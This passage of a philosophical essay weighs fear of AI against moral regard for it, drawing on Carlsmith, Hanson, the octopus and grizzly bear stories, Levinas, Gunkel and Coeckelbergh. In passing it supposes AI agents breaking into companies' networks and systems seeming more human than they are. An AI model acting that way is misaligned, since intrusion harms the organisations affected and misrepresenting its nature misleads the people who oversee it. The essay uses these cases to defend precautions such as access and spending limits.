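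Some differences justify fear. If a neighbour called Bob enjoys killing people, parents are right to keep their children away from him, and nobody would call them prejudiced. Carlsmith adds that all of ethics draws lines between things that differ, since it lets us eat apples but not babies. He thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AI will have human-like values from the fact that developers will train it to fit into the human economy. We also cannot assume that laws will still protect people if AI systems hold most of the power to enforce them.

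Hanson also argues that the values of future humans may drift so far that we would find their world as horrifying as one run by AI. Carlsmith replies that, if we care about what the future is like, this would be a reason to influence the values of both future humans and AIs. But he shares some of Hanson's discomfort with trying to control the values of those who come after us. If the ancient Greeks had tried to make us more like them, we would be glad that they failed.

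This dispute is largely about forecasts, so evidence can help settle it. Someone who fears AI only because it is unfamiliar is doing what Hanson describes, but limiting an agent's access to a computer network because similar agents have broken into other companies' systems is a response to how those agents behaved.

### The octopus and the bears

In the first essay of the same series, Carlsmith regrets that people think of AI mainly as a tool or a competitor. The documentary *My Octopus Teacher* shows another way to meet a strange mind. The filmmaker Craig Foster dives every day in a kelp forest off South Africa, where he finds an octopus. She is wary at first, but one day he moves his hand slightly towards her and she reaches out an arm to touch it. Later she rides on his hand. Carlsmith admires how gently Foster approaches her, and wishes that people could meet AI with some of the same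 curiosity and respect.

Carlsmith then turns to Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among bears in Alaska. Treadwell talked to the bears, petted them and said he would die for them. He refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003, a bear killed him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clear the site said Treadwell had behaved as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith thinks AI systems will be more like the reverse, because developers train them to seem human, and some systems may have reasons to seem more human than they are.

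Foster and Treadwell were both gentle, but an octopus couldn't do Foster much harm, while a bear could easily kill a man. Treadwell's case also meets the threshold rule. Bear spray is cheap and Treadwell lost his life, so even a small chance of an attack would have been reason enough to carry it. Carrying it wouldn't have threatened a bear that left people alone, and he could have loved the bears just as much.

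Werner Herzog, who directed *Grizzly Man*, a film about Treadwell, saw only "the overwhelming indifference of nature" in the bears' faces. Carlsmith is reluctant to go that far, because a creature that kills people may still have experiences that matter. He writes that enemy soldiers have fears and anxious mothers, but that this doesn't make it wrong to fight them.

### Responsibility before knowledge

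Emmanuel Levinas used the word "Other" earlier, in *Totality and Infinity* (1961), where he argued that another person always exceeds any idea I can form of them. If I try to fit them entirely into my own categories, I treat them as something to possess. Meeting them face to face stops this. Levinas uses "face" to mean the way another person confronts me, exposed and defenceless, with the demand that I not kill. My responsibility begins in that meeting, before I know what the person is like, and it doesn't depend on getting anything back.

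Levinas therefore starts, like (B), from someone we cannot fully understand, but concludes that we have an obligation to that person, not that the person is a threat. Both conclusions can be true, because a doctor may have to treat a stranger without knowing whether he is violent. Levinas also recognised that there is always a third person, whose claims I have to weigh against those of the one in front of me, and that this is why people need laws and institutions. Treadwell's girlfriend died too, and anyone who trusts an AI system out of generosity may likewise be putting other people at risk without their agreement.

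The philosopher David Gunkel applies Levinas's approach to machines in *The Machine Question* (2012) and *Robot Rights* (2018). Philosophers usually ask whether a thing has some property that earns it moral consideration, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer. Gunkel objects that they can't agree on which property matters, and that nobody can observe it directly in another being. He argues that in practice we respond to others first and decide afterwards what they are. On his view, it is an open question whether a robot can have a "face" in Levinas's sense, and engineers can't answer it just by inspecting the robot.

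Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher of technology, makes the related argument in *Growing Moral Relations* (2012) that moral standing grows out of relationships, including how people talk about a thing and live with it. A farmer who names a pig, for instance, may find it harder to send the pig to slaughter, though the name changes nothing inside the animal. Similarly, people who call a robot "she" may come to treat it differently from those who call it "it".

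This describes human behaviour well, but it is a risky basis for deciding what we owe others. A company could win moral standing for its chatbot by giving it a charming voice, while a person whom nobody talks to would seem to lose some. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can reply that people may criticise a relationship and change it, but it is hard to see how people would criticise it without asking what the being is like and whether anything can harm it.

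Another objection is that the face-to-face relation presupposes a vulnerable being. Levinas's examples are the stranger, the widow and the orphan, and the command not to kill makes sense only towards someone who can die. A program whose owner can restore it from a backup may have nothing comparable to lose. Gunkel could answer that vulnerability is another property we would have to detect from outside, and that Levinas was unsure which beings have a face. When asked about animals, Levinas said he didn't know whether a snake has one. This is a fair reply, but it leaves us uncertain about machines and doesn't show that we have duties to them.

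Salib and Goldstein have a similar complaint about the search for the right property, so they base AI rights on how an AI behaves and what would keep people safe. That way, nobody has to settle whether it is conscious. They accept, though, that it would be a moral catastrophe to deny protection to AI systems that can suffer, if there are any. The threshold rule therefore applies to our treatment of AI as well. If there is a small chance that a system can suffer, it makes sense to avoid hurting it when we would give up little by doing so. This wouldn't be a reason to remove the travel program's spending limit, because the limit would hardly hurt the program even if it could suffer, and it protects an owner who certainly can.
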